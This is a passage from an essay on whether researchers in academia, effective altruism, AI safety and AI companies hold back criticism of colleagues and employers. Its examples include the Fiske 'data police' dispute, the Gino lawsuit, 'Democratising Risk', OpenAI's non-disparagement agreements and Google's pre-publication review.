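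According to Hullman, researchers in these fields accept criticism in peer review and in the questions after a conference presentation. Outside those settings, a person who criticises published work risks moral disapproval, such as being accused of "gate-keeping" or of making the field less inclusive. Hullman thought many people assumed open criticism would make the field look less successful and would discourage junior researchers, particularly those who make it more diverse. A later section examines whether harsh criticism drives people out.

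Even face-to-face criticism could seem improper. When Hullman's colleague gave a seminar at another university, a professor there made blunt remarks and the two argued about the research. The colleague thought this was normal, but sensed that students in the audience found it embarrassing. Hullman saw a similar reaction when a senior academic asked the main speaker several critical questions at an online workshop.

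Hullman dislikes conflict and has described softening critiques with praise. Hullman sometimes writes about a problem common to many papers so that no author feels singled out. These habits keep some of the criticism public, but readers may not learn which papers have the problem.

Several economists replied to Hullman's post, which appeared on a statistics blog. One found the situation hard to believe, since economists are known for harsh seminars in which audiences tell speakers what they really think. Another, who had trained as a physicist, recalled listening to his wife rehearse a chemistry job talk. He thought his questions were easy, but after fifteen minutes she swore at him and asked what his problem was.

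Other commenters doubted that economics was so open. One economist wrote that criticising people in public was a privilege of those at the top, who sometimes used it to show dominance. Another commenter thought that rival schools of economists attacked each other and that well-connected friends protected a career better than sound arguments did. If they are right, junior economists may hold back a good deal of criticism even when seminars are full of objections. A former fellow at the US National Science Foundation had watched panels from several fields assess grant proposals. The panels closest to the fellow's own field were easily the nastiest, but their scores covered a similar range to those of other fields, so harsh manners are a poor guide to how strictly people judge.

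These accounts come from people who chose to discuss criticism on a blog known for it. They make it plausible that customs differ greatly between fields, but cannot show by how much. Gelman (2016) gave a similar account of statistics and political science in *What has happened down here is the winds have changed*, saying that people in those fields criticised methods openly and that leading figures mostly accepted the criticism.

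Surveys reach more people, but the best-known ones ask about something other than criticising research in one's own community. One asked US psychology professors about ten taboo conclusions. Young (2024), in *Self-censorship, controversy and taboo in psychological science*, reports that the researchers emailed 4,603 professors at the country's top 100 graduate programmes and that 470 answered at least some questions. Many respondents felt no reluctance to share their views, while others felt extreme reluctance. They worried about attacks on social media, ostracism and stigma.

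Only 10% of the professors contacted responded, so the survey's estimates could be far off. If, hypothetically, 30% of respondents were reluctant to speak, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. The respondents resembled the whole group demographically, which makes the extremes unlikely. But professors who feel strongly about self-censorship may have been more willing to take part, and frightened ones may not have responded because they distrusted the promise of anonymity.

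The survey asked about taboo topics, so even if everyone had responded, it would not measure how reluctant academics are to criticise a colleague's methods. When asked how peers should treat scholars who publish taboo conclusions, respondents strongly supported normal scientific criticism, such as journal commentaries, and gave little support to withdrawing invitations to speak. However, it is easier to approve of commentaries in general than to write one about a colleague.

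A more useful survey would ask academics whether they had found a serious flaw in a published paper in the past year, whom they had told, and why they had not told anyone else. The answers could distinguish academics who stayed quiet out of fear from those who lacked time, which questions about general freedom to speak cannot do.

### What happens to critics

Psychologists argued openly about the treatment of critics in 2016. For several years, researchers had been repeating well-known experiments and often failing to get the original results, and much of the discussion had moved to blogs and social media. Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, wrote a guest column about online critics for the association's magazine. In a draft that leaked in September, she described "self-appointed data police" and said that people were leaving the field because of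 "methodological terrorism".

Many of the replies objected that Fiske had accused people without naming them or describing what they had done. A blogger for *Discover* magazine argued in *Terrorist Fiske Jab* that anyone harassing scientists ought to be named, and that examples would show which critics Fiske considered acceptable. Tal Yarkoni (2016), a psychologist, did not doubt that Fiske had heard from distressed colleagues, but pointed out that nobody knew how typical they were. He rewrote Fiske's paragraph twice, attributing the distress first to the poor quality of published research and then to bullying by doctoral supervisors. Each version sounded equally alarming, and none contained any numbers.

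Gelman thought Fiske was following what he called the "research incumbency rule", by which people treat a paper as true once an approved journal has published it. He argued that weak research, as well as criticism, could damage careers. For each researcher whose mistakes critics had exposed, several careful ones might have lost jobs to rivals with flashier but weaker results. His reply also discussed a 2005 paper that Fiske had co-written. Nick Brown had recalculated two of its key statistics and got 1.8 and 3.3 instead of the published 5.03 and 11.14. Gelman said the example was relevant because it illustrated an outdated approach to research. But readers may also have concluded that if they complain about critics, they can expect those critics to examine their papers.

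Fiske removed the word "terrorism" from the published version, *A Call to Change Science's Culture of Shaming* (2016), and said vicious attacks were rare. She wrote that dozens of people had told her about such attacks but feared retaliation if they spoke publicly. She preferred criticism to reach authors privately or through moderated exchanges, such as published comments with a reply.

People who disagreed with Fiske were nervous too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Draft of Observer Column Sparks Strong Social Media Response* invited comments on the draft. One early-career researcher replied that remarks like Fiske's, rather than those of critics, made a career in psychology less appealing. The researcher took the column to mean that powerful academics could insult people outside peer-reviewed journals, while junior academics could not even criticise a study there. A commenter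 who agreed with Fiske reported being put on a "list of shame" in a Facebook group, next to a known fraudster. Many people in both groups may have kept quiet, but nobody in the dispute counted them.

People who repeat other scientists' experiments have also attracted insults. Yarkoni recalled that in 2014 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert had called a large group of them "shameless little bullies". Such remarks show that failing to reproduce a famous result can annoy prominent people, but not how often anyone loses a job or a grant over it. The study of critical letters by Chen and colleagues does not show this either, because it followed the careers of the people criticised, not the critics.

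Accusing a named scientist of fraud is much riskier than disputing a method. Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, professors who write the blog Data Colada, found what they considered evidence of fabricated data in four studies co-written by Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School. *Any update on the lawsuit?* recounts how they took their concerns to Harvard first. After a year and a half, Harvard concluded that they were right, asked journals to retract the papers and put Gino on unpaid leave. The three then published their findings. Gino, who denies any misconduct, sued them and Harvard for $25 million in August 2023.

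In September 2024, a federal judge dismissed all of Francesca Gino's claims against the three bloggers, all professors (Baek, 2024, *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Charges Against Harvard*). Academics had warned that the lawsuit could discourage people from investigating misconduct, and supporters gave more than $378,000 towards the bloggers' defence. In July 2025, the judge ruled that Gino did not have to pay the bloggers' legal expenses (Byrne, 2025, *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*).

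Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. On 2 November 2026, the judge in her lawsuit ruled for the university on all eight remaining claims, but he did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Later that month, Gino asked him to reconsider her claim that Harvard had broken her contract. At that point there was no final judgment, and Harvard's defamation claim against her was still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

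The critics' legal victory took thirteen months and a large amount of other people's money. Few researchers could count on that much support, so the case may well deter some from alleging fraud. It matters less for everyday criticism. A researcher who writes that an experiment had too few participants is not accusing anyone of dishonesty and has much less reason to expect a lawsuit.

### After a leading scientist dies

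If academics hold back out of deference to powerful colleagues, a field should change when one of those colleagues dies. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared them with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

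Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that leader is alive. Few of the leaders they studied were editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so they had probably not kept many rivals out directly. Outsiders may have stayed away because they expected the leader's circle to be unwelcoming, which would resemble self-censorship. They may also have thought the leader was brilliant enough to reach the interesting results first.

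The study measured who entered a field, and a newcomer can take research in a new direction without criticising anyone. So it supports the idea that eminent scientists discourage alternatives to their own approach, but it does not show that colleagues withheld objections to those scientists' papers. The scientists were also among the most successful in their fields, and most academics who might be criticised have far less influence over what others choose to study.

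## Are effective altruists and AI safety researchers afraid to criticise each other?

Effective altruists disagree about this, and most argue from their own experience. Some say critics lose grants and jobs, while others say critics get conference invitations and sometimes prize money. Nobody has counted how many people have had each experience, so the evidence is mainly a few episodes and many forum comments.

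### Who is nervous about whom

In early 2023, Ozzie Gooen considered, pair by pair, which groups in effective altruism felt uncomfortable criticising each other. Gooen evaluates longtermist projects, which aim to improve the distant future, and has been an employee, a manager, a board member and a funder. He relied on anecdotes, introspection and management books. He wanted to describe the problem and did not claim to show that it was severe. One reader of his draft didn't think it was a problem.

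Effective altruists evaluate global health charities quite openly. Gooen thinks this is partly because GiveWell's staff were not friends with the people who ran these charities when it began rating them. GiveWell also focuses on the charities it considers best, and organisations cooperate more readily with an evaluator who clearly likes their work. Even in this field, Gooen knew of little systematic research on mediocre charities. Donors looking for the best option have no use for it, and he suspected that publishing it would also cause resentment.

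AI safety groups and other longtermist organisations seldom receive such evaluations, and many of the people who could write them are the groups' social peers. They all go to the same conferences, as does Gooen. He admired Larks's annual reviews but noted that they contained little negative feedback. AI safety researchers do argue candidly about strategies and lines of research, so the main gap is in public judgements of particular organisations. Gooen did not attribute all of this to discomfort, since evaluation is expensive and a donor with few organisations to choose from may gain little from a ranking.

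Members seemed especially nervous about funders and senior leaders. The movement has only a few large funders, they tend to agree with each other, and Gooen thought this might remain true for decades. Someone who doesn't know them well can feel that upsetting one would mean a lifetime ban from almost every senior position. Gooen knew many of them personally and respected most of them, but was still nervous around them.

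Because the funders agree, a critic who offends one is more likely to lose them all. A researcher can survive losing one funder but may have to change careers after losing every one. Gooen put the chance that an employee's honest criticism causes resentment at about 3%. Suppose the same figure applied to each of five funders. If they judged independently, a critic would have a 14% chance of offending at least one but practically no chance of offending all five. If they shared a single opinion, the chance of offending all five would be 3%.

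Funders find public criticism awkward too. Gooen had very rarely seen a funder say anything bad about an organisation in public. Funders decline to fund it instead, which tells outsiders little. They may also leave criticism of themselves unanswered, because replying to a weak criticism can look like bullying, and leaders have little time and many critics. Gooen thought it was disastrous for trust that funders could stay silent in public and still act on their displeasure in private. A critic who hears nothing cannot tell whether the funder has forgotten the criticism or is holding it against them.

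One commenter doubted that awkwardness explained the silence of powerful people, arguing that managers who dislike an employee's work can fire the employee and so gain nothing by criticising it in public. Gooen replied that middle managers often can't fire people easily, and that nobody can fire a former employee who makes false statements online. His reply applies less to funders, who can end a relationship by turning down the next application.

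### The reviewers of "Democratising Risk"

The best-known report of pressure concerns *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a paper that criticised the study of existential risks, threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argued that the field's existing methods were not yet fit for purpose and might increase harm. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which measures a catastrophe largely by the technologically advanced future that humanity would lose.

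*Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), a forum post that accompanied the paper, describes how people reacted to drafts. The published version was the 28th. More than 20 people reviewed it, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics. Many effective altruists among the reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the paper. Others alleged poor scholarship or bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Senior scholars said privately that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Other effective altruists agreed with them and thanked them privately, but asked them to keep the agreement secret.

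Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. Funders quickly replied in the comments that they were not. Nick Beckstead, a grant-maker, promised not to count such criticism against the authors or their institutions in his decisions. Open Philanthropy replied that whoever had warned the pair did not speak for it. The head of EA Funds, another grant-maker, wanted to fund more critiques, and William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, offered to help people find money to write them.

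Anyone can read the paper and the funders' promises, but not the private conversations. Cremer protected the privacy of the reviewers who had applied pressure. A commenter called Rubi asked what the reviewers had done to try to prevent publication, and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. Cremer replied at length to Rubi's objections to the paper but did not answer those questions. The answers matter because a reviewer who advises against publication may sincerely think the paper is bad. Rubi also thought the paper was poorly argued, mainly because it covered too much and skipped the obvious counterarguments.

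A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, compared the warnings with what was publicly known about grants. The Future of Humanity Institute employed dozens of researchers and had received steady funding from Open Philanthropy, and that funding seemed very unlikely to stop because of one paper. Open Philanthropy's grants database listed no grants to the Cambridge centre. The commenter disclosed that they were about to start work at Open Philanthropy. The comparison makes retaliation against either institute look improbable, but it is weaker evidence about how a grant-maker would treat Cremer or Kemp if they applied as individuals.

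Cremer largely agreed. She had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their arguments unconvincing, and her own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that they would not retaliate. She was troubled that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding believed in the threat and acted on it. A tolerant funder cannot easily solve this problem, because a junior researcher whose supervisor advises against publishing has to worry about the supervisor, whatever the funder has promised.

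Some forum members later believed that Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement who was already in conflict with several of its members, had been a third author at an earlier stage, but another commenter denied it. If Torres was involved, some reviewers may have been reacting to Torres more than to the argument. One reader thought this made no difference, since pressure to remove an author would have been just as bad.

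### After the FTX collapse

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and the collapse made members of the movement ask what else people had been afraid to say.

In January 2023, about ten anonymous effective altruists published "Doing EA Better", a critique of more than 20,000 words that they had mostly written before FTX collapsed. Most worked on existential risk, and most either had insecure jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They said many people agreed with them in private but kept quiet to protect their careers. In their view, the movement welcomes "shallow" critiques, such as a suggestion to rate a project 12% higher, but resists "deep" ones that question its basic assumptions or leading figures.

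One of their examples is an essay on conflicts of interest that someone entered in a contest for criticism of the movement. Written before FTX collapsed, it warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entrant used a pseudonym for fear of harm to their career, and won nothing. The pseudonym is good evidence that one critic was afraid, but losing the contest is weak evidence that the movement suppressed the warning, because most contest entries win nothing.

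They claimed more broadly that deep criticism drastically reduces a person's chance of funding. Their evidence was mainly indirect, including the kinds of projects that won grants, the similar backgrounds of the grant-makers and the experience of Cremer and Kemp. They believed that funders who promised tolerance were sincere, but found the promise hard to trust. When a reader asked for examples of suppressed work, they answered that there would naturally be few, since frightened people don't publish. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim very hard to test. The critique was popular, receiving 261 points from forum voters and some 400 comments, but that doesn't show how a grant-maker would have treated its authors had they used their own names.

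In *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, RobertM (2023) expressed surprise at the same reluctance. After moving to Berkeley in 2022 to work on LessWrong, RobertM kept hearing that people were holding back criticism. Most of them feared annoying an important funder, either by attacking ideas it supported or by using public evidence to question its honesty. The post describes one person's experience, as RobertM acknowledged, and does not identify the people who were afraid or the funders they feared.

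RobertM thought people overestimated the penalty for speaking out, but argued that they should accept it even if it was real. If a funder drops an honest critic, others can respond only if they have seen both the criticism and the loss of the grant. A few public cases would be enough to establish a pattern. But RobertM admitted to being unusually safe, as an experienced software engineer who could return to industry if rejected by every funder in the field, and recognised that many others had no such alternative.

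One reader replied that they had once put other people's fears down to social anxiety. They then applied for a job at a central longtermist organisation, which immediately rejected them because they did not accept longtermism. They had explained their doubts in a post that the movement's introductory handbook now features as its critical piece on longtermism. The reader found the organisation kind and professional and did not resent the decision, but concluded that anxious colleagues' fears were more justified than they had seemed.

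Leaders also held back after FTX collapsed. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, explained in *My takes on the FTX situation will mostly be cold, not hot* that an unusually large number of people would read anything he wrote, including some who wanted a juicy story or hoped to harm the movement. He expected to learn more and do less damage by waiting. This was partly self-censorship, since he anticipated a hostile reaction, and partly ordinary caution, since he didn't yet know what had happened.

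### The dispute over burner accounts

By February 2023, so many people were criticising the movement from throwaway accounts that a forum member called Quinn complained in *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*. One commenter skimmed a few days of discussion for about five minutes and found ten recently created anonymous accounts. Quinn thought some of the people using them were cowardly, but wrote that if they were responding sensibly to real risks, the community should change whatever made them afraid.

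Several commenters doubted the risks were real. One suspected an information cascade, in which a few claims of retaliation lead some critics to post anonymously, their anonymity makes the claims look true, and more critics then post anonymously too. Another suggested people exaggerate their fear of losing work because it sounds more respectable than a fear of odd looks. This commenter thought movement organisations punish disloyalty about as much as other white-collar employers do, but in the cases they knew of, the cause was an internal power struggle or practical support for a disfavoured organisation, never a forum post.

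The number of burner accounts can't establish whether effective altruists are afraid to criticise each other, because some people use them for reasons that have nothing to do with other effective altruists. One user spoke freely at a local EA meeting but stayed anonymous online to avoid journalists. Another worked in an unrelated profession where reputation mattered. If almost as many people would use burner accounts in a perfectly tolerant movement, counting the accounts reveals very little about how tolerant this one is.

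Critics who had used their own names described good experiences. One had criticised eleven organisations, including Open Philanthropy, CEA and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, and guessed that doing so had been helpful overall. Another participant, Plant, had criticised GiveWell's methods, and GiveWell liked the criticism so much that it started a contest to attract more and paid Plant tens of thousands of dollars. Plant still thought that people could reasonably expect trouble for some kinds of criticism, and that the prize money didn't prove them wrong.

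An employee of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement, said that it ignored applicants' forum history when hiring and relied mainly on test tasks. Several of the forum's most highly rated users worked there. A colleague added that an excellent post might prompt an invitation to apply but would give no advantage afterwards. If the policy works as they described, neither an unpopular comment nor a brave and accurate one affects whether an applicant is hired there.

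An organisation may tolerate different things from applicants than from staff. Saulius Šimčikas, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, said that its management had told him off for an email to Open Philanthropy in which he wrote that wild animal welfare was not very promising and that effective altruists should not fund many researchers to study it. But a contractor at a different research organisation, who publicly disagreed with the organisation's views, felt only mild pressure to conform and had no trouble renewing the contract.

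In the most direct allegation of retaliation in the burner accounts thread, an anonymous user said that an influential senior figure had explicitly refused to support their project because of their opinions. The senior figure had not specified which opinions. The user inferred that the problem was their criticism of senior people and their organisations, since nobody had ever objected to their other views. Readers could not check the refusal or the inference. Another commenter passed on a rumour that an employer had rejected a candidate after learning from their public writing that they were not a longtermist, but the commenter had heard this only from the candidate.

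A commenter called Robi proposed an experiment. Robi would publish a draft grant application, ask grant-makers how much they would give, then post a harsh attack on them and submit the application. When someone pointed out that the grant-makers could read about the plan on the forum, Robi suggested using a stand-in with no known connection to Robi. A single application would prove little even if the plan stayed hidden, because grant-makers often reject good proposals. If criticism cut applicants' chances of success from 50% to 30%, researchers would need about 90 critics and 90 similar non-critics to detect the difference reliably.

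A survey would be easier, and both sides have asked for one. Gooen suggested asking each group how comfortable it felt about criticising the others, and ran a few quick Twitter polls that he described as very biased. Rethink Priorities surveyed the community in December 2023 and January 2024. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, average satisfaction had fallen to 6.77, from 6.99 after the FTX collapse, 39% of respondents had become less involved over the past year, and 46% wanted more reform of the community. Those figures show discontent, but they don't show whether people were afraid to criticise each other.

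### How both sides can be right

If retaliation is rare, most critics will truthfully report that nothing bad happened to them. Suppose 3% of public critics suffer serious harm. In a random group of ten critics, there is a 74% chance that none has been harmed. Even if all ten recommended speaking out, someone whose income depends on a few funders could sensibly decide against it. Harmed critics are also less likely to join the discussion, since some will have left the movement and others will be afraid of making things worse.

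Reactions may also depend on the target. Gaensbauer (2022), in *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism*, complained that nobody could suggest improvements to an organisation without someone treating the suggestion as sabotage. The post gave no specific incidents, and several readers had seen the opposite. One of them, Mauricio, knew of groups that had responded respectfully to substantial criticism and, in one case, made large changes. But he noticed that most of these examples were private, concerned tactics or avoided singling out a person or an organisation. He expected people to be more defensive about public, personal criticism, and thought this might be acceptable because such criticism is harder to get right and does more damage when wrong.

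Effective altruists regularly invited the philosopher David Thorstad to speak at their events because of his critical blog, then called Ineffective Altruism. He found that they read his longest and most technical criticisms closely, and were more open to criticism than many other communities he belonged to. But he had been frightened at times, and could not say that he had never had to change his tone to be heard. The papers listed with his podcast interview, *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, include "Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk" and "Against the singularity hypothesis". A reader can accept every argument in such papers without concluding that a particular laboratory is wasting its grant.

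Similarly, a participant in the burner accounts thread said that complaints about conflicts of interest or the use of power were more likely to have social consequences than technical criticism such as Plant's. This fits much of the testimony, but not all of it. The commenter who had criticised eleven organisations by name reported benefiting, and "Democratising Risk" drew hostility although most of the paper concerned methods and theory. But it also discussed the work of leading scholars in its authors' small field, so some readers may have taken it personally.

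The risk of criticising also depends on the critic's position. One commenter claimed to have benefited from controversial posts, and another replied that the first was close to the movement's leaders and had usually defended their views against those of ordinary members. If Loury's argument about reputation is right, such a critic will be safer than an unknown newcomer.

Some disputes about retaliation are disputes about fit. A longtermist organisation that rejects someone for doubting longtermism may believe it is choosing staff who share its purpose, as a vegetarian charity might avoid hiring a meat-eater. To the applicant, the same decision shows that people who publish doubts are turned down for jobs. Quinn's response to "Doing EA Better" shows how hard it is to distinguish fit from retaliation. Quinn told its writers that they might be happier in another philanthropic community. A reader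 then asked whether Quinn would be less likely to hire them if they had used their names. Quinn, who did not run an organisation, answered that this was plausible, and thought it good and efficient for some projects to reject people who disagreed with them.

Critics can also be harmed without anyone deciding to punish them. Karnofsky said he thought less of people who misled others, but tried not to think less of people merely for expressing a view. But one man in the thread had taken an anonymous post as an attack on people like himself and his wife. He knew this reading was uncharitable, yet admitted that he would not be able to put the post out of his mind if he ever had to assess its author for a job.

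Indifference may be more common than any of this. Matthew Dahlhausen, replying to Gaensbauer, wrote that he had met apathy several times and considered it as damaging as hostility. In his experience, critics who did not share an organisation's outlook needed an enormous amount of evidence just to get its attention. After the FTX collapse, Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, said it was annoying that MacAskill had only then acknowledged that he had been wrong to give certain measures a low priority. When critics give up because they are ignored, an observer could easily mistake their silence for fear.

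### Criticising Anthropic

In 2023, Gooen treated criticism of AI companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind as a separate matter, because the main worry there was public backlash rather than bad feeling within the movement. That distinction is harder to maintain for Anthropic, where many community members now work. Karnofsky joined in January 2025, and Joe Carlsmith also left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. A researcher who criticises Anthropic's safety work today may be criticising friends, former grant-makers and possible future employers.

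The most specific testimony comes from *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, an undated blog post by Brangus. Many people who work on AI safety had told Brangus that they consciously criticised the leading AI companies less in public to stay on good terms with them. One motive was to keep access to the companies' models. Safety groups often need to study large models, and companies sometimes let them do so before release. A group that loses this access may be unable to continue its research, even if its funding is secure.

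Brangus did not name these people or say how many there were. The account is still better evidence than a guess about motives, because Brangus was reporting what people said about their own behaviour. Brangus also wrote that friends had found that when they did not criticise someone in AI safety, readers wrongly assumed they were great admirers. Similarly, Anthropic's employees sometimes cited specific praise as evidence that the company as a whole was good.

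Others have only speculated about why people keep quiet. In *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety*, a forum member suspected that many safety advocates would not denounce Anthropic because they hoped to work there. The writer also wondered whether Open Philanthropy's personal ties to the company steered the field away from campaigning against AI laboratories. A commenter who claimed no inside knowledge suggested, more simply, that many people think Anthropic is less likely than its competitors to cause a catastrophe.

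Some people have changed their minds in Anthropic's favour, and if they stop criticising the company for that reason, they are not censoring themselves. *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically* describes how its author used to attack the company because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was building superintelligence despite putting the chance of near-extinction at around 25%. The author later decided that singling out Anthropic was a mistake, because it had a safety team and a better safety culture than OpenAI.

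Criticising Anthropic has not become taboo among effective altruists either. Between 2025 and early 2026, members published long attacks on the company on the movement's own forum, accusing it of misleading the public about its ties to effective altruism and of weakening its safety commitments. These attacks concern the company's conduct, and critics could base them on public statements and news reports. But showing that one of its safety experiments is unsound may require its models, its data or help from its staff.

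## What can AI company staff say about their employer's research?

AI company employees who think a colleague's paper is weak face the same awkwardness as academics, and they can also lose their jobs for saying so. Their contracts may forbid them to criticise the company, even after they leave, and the company may insist on approving papers before publication. Employees may also hold back because they depend on the company's shares, need its managers' goodwill to get their next job, or like the people whose research they would be criticising.

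Needing the job, having signed a contract, or needing permission to publish can each be enough to silence someone. A wealthy former employee who never needs another job may have signed a contract that limits what they can say, and a new recruit who has signed nothing unusual still can't publish internal test results without permission.

### Contracts that forbid criticism

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, dates the practice to 2017 or earlier. The promise covered any act that might damage the company's finances or reputation, and anyone who broke it had unlimited personal liability for the damage. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the agreements in May 2024. She wrote that even acknowledging the agreement broke it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

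OpenAI used pay that employees had already earned to get them to sign agreements to stay silent. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. OpenAI employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars, or be unable to sell it. In an ordinary severance deal, a company offers extra money in return for silence, and an employee who declines is no worse off.

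Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. He kept the equity because OpenAI backed down once journalists reported the agreements.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed without reading them closely. People deciding whether to sign could not know that OpenAI would never carry out the threat, so it mattered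 little to them that the company never had.

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their promise not to criticise it. Agreements in which both sides had made that promise stayed in force. *OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong post, suggested that some prominent safety researchers might never have received the message. Outsiders could not easily check, because anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so.

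The secrecy also made it hard to interpret what former employees said about OpenAI. Some of them went on to work in AI policy or AI evaluation, where people relied on their opinion of the company. If one of them had never criticised OpenAI, readers could not tell whether that person approved of the company, feared losing their savings or had not thought about it.

Anthropic had used such agreements too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong in mid-2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had put standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that people who had signed were free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this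 point. A critic who had seen some of the agreements replied that they were perfectly clear and forbade signers to mention them. McCandlish then clarified that signers could now speak about the agreements even if a confidentiality clause had stopped them before, and that Anthropic would continue to honour its existing obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's, because an employee who refused them lost only the severance offer. But they could have had the same effect on readers, who would not have known that a former employee had accepted money to stay quiet.

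### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

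They asked AI companies to make four commitments. The companies would not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity. They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may speak publicly about risks as long as they protect trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

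All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names, while the one then at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda, signed openly. Five people are too few to compare the two companies, but the anonymous signatures show that some OpenAI staff still felt unsafe signing openly weeks after the company had dropped its exit agreements.

The companies have partly met these requests. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and runs a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In the same month, Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage anyone from publicly raising safety concerns. None of these measures meets the most demanding request, which was to let staff publish confidential information after internal complaints fail.

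The letter was about risks. An employee who thinks a colleague's safety test measures the wrong thing could present this as a risk, since the company may release a dangerous model because of the test's results. But most weak papers have no such direct consequence, and the letter's principles would do little to help someone who wanted to criticise one.

### Review before publication

Companies have good reasons to read their employees' papers before publication. A draft may reveal trade secrets, expose customers' data or explain how to attack a product, and a colleague may catch a mistake. But this review also lets managers hold back a paper because it is embarrassing.

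Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google in 2020 is the best-known case. Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google. She had written a paper about the dangers of large language models with Google colleagues and linguists at the University of Washington. The paper covered the models' energy use, the biases they absorb from text and their ability to write fluently without understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, while Gebru maintained that the company had fired her.

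Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had sent the paper for review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean's objections may have been correct, but if Le Roux's experience was typical, Google held Gebru's paper to a scholarly standard that it did not usually apply. That would resemble the inconsistency that Clark and colleagues described in ethics boards.

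Google could not suppress the paper, because some of its authors did not work there. They presented it at a conference in March 2021, with a note that some of the seven authors had removed their names at their employer's request.

Later in December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, managers had asked authors not to portray Google's technology negatively. A senior manager reviewing a paper on content recommendation systems told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Dean said that Google supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process, since too many checks could become cumbersome.

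Commercial competition later gave companies another reason to hold papers back. In April 2025, the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former research scientists and reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. One researcher said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT out of concern that it would look like an attack on a rival. Google DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said it did not block papers on security weaknesses and regularly published them after warning the affected developer.

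If the researcher's account is right, Google DeepMind withheld criticism of a competitor out of politeness, a practice similar to Larks's non-aggression convention. Companies that follow such a rule leave academics and non-profit groups to find the mistakes in competitors' research, though these groups have less computing power and often less expertise than the companies.

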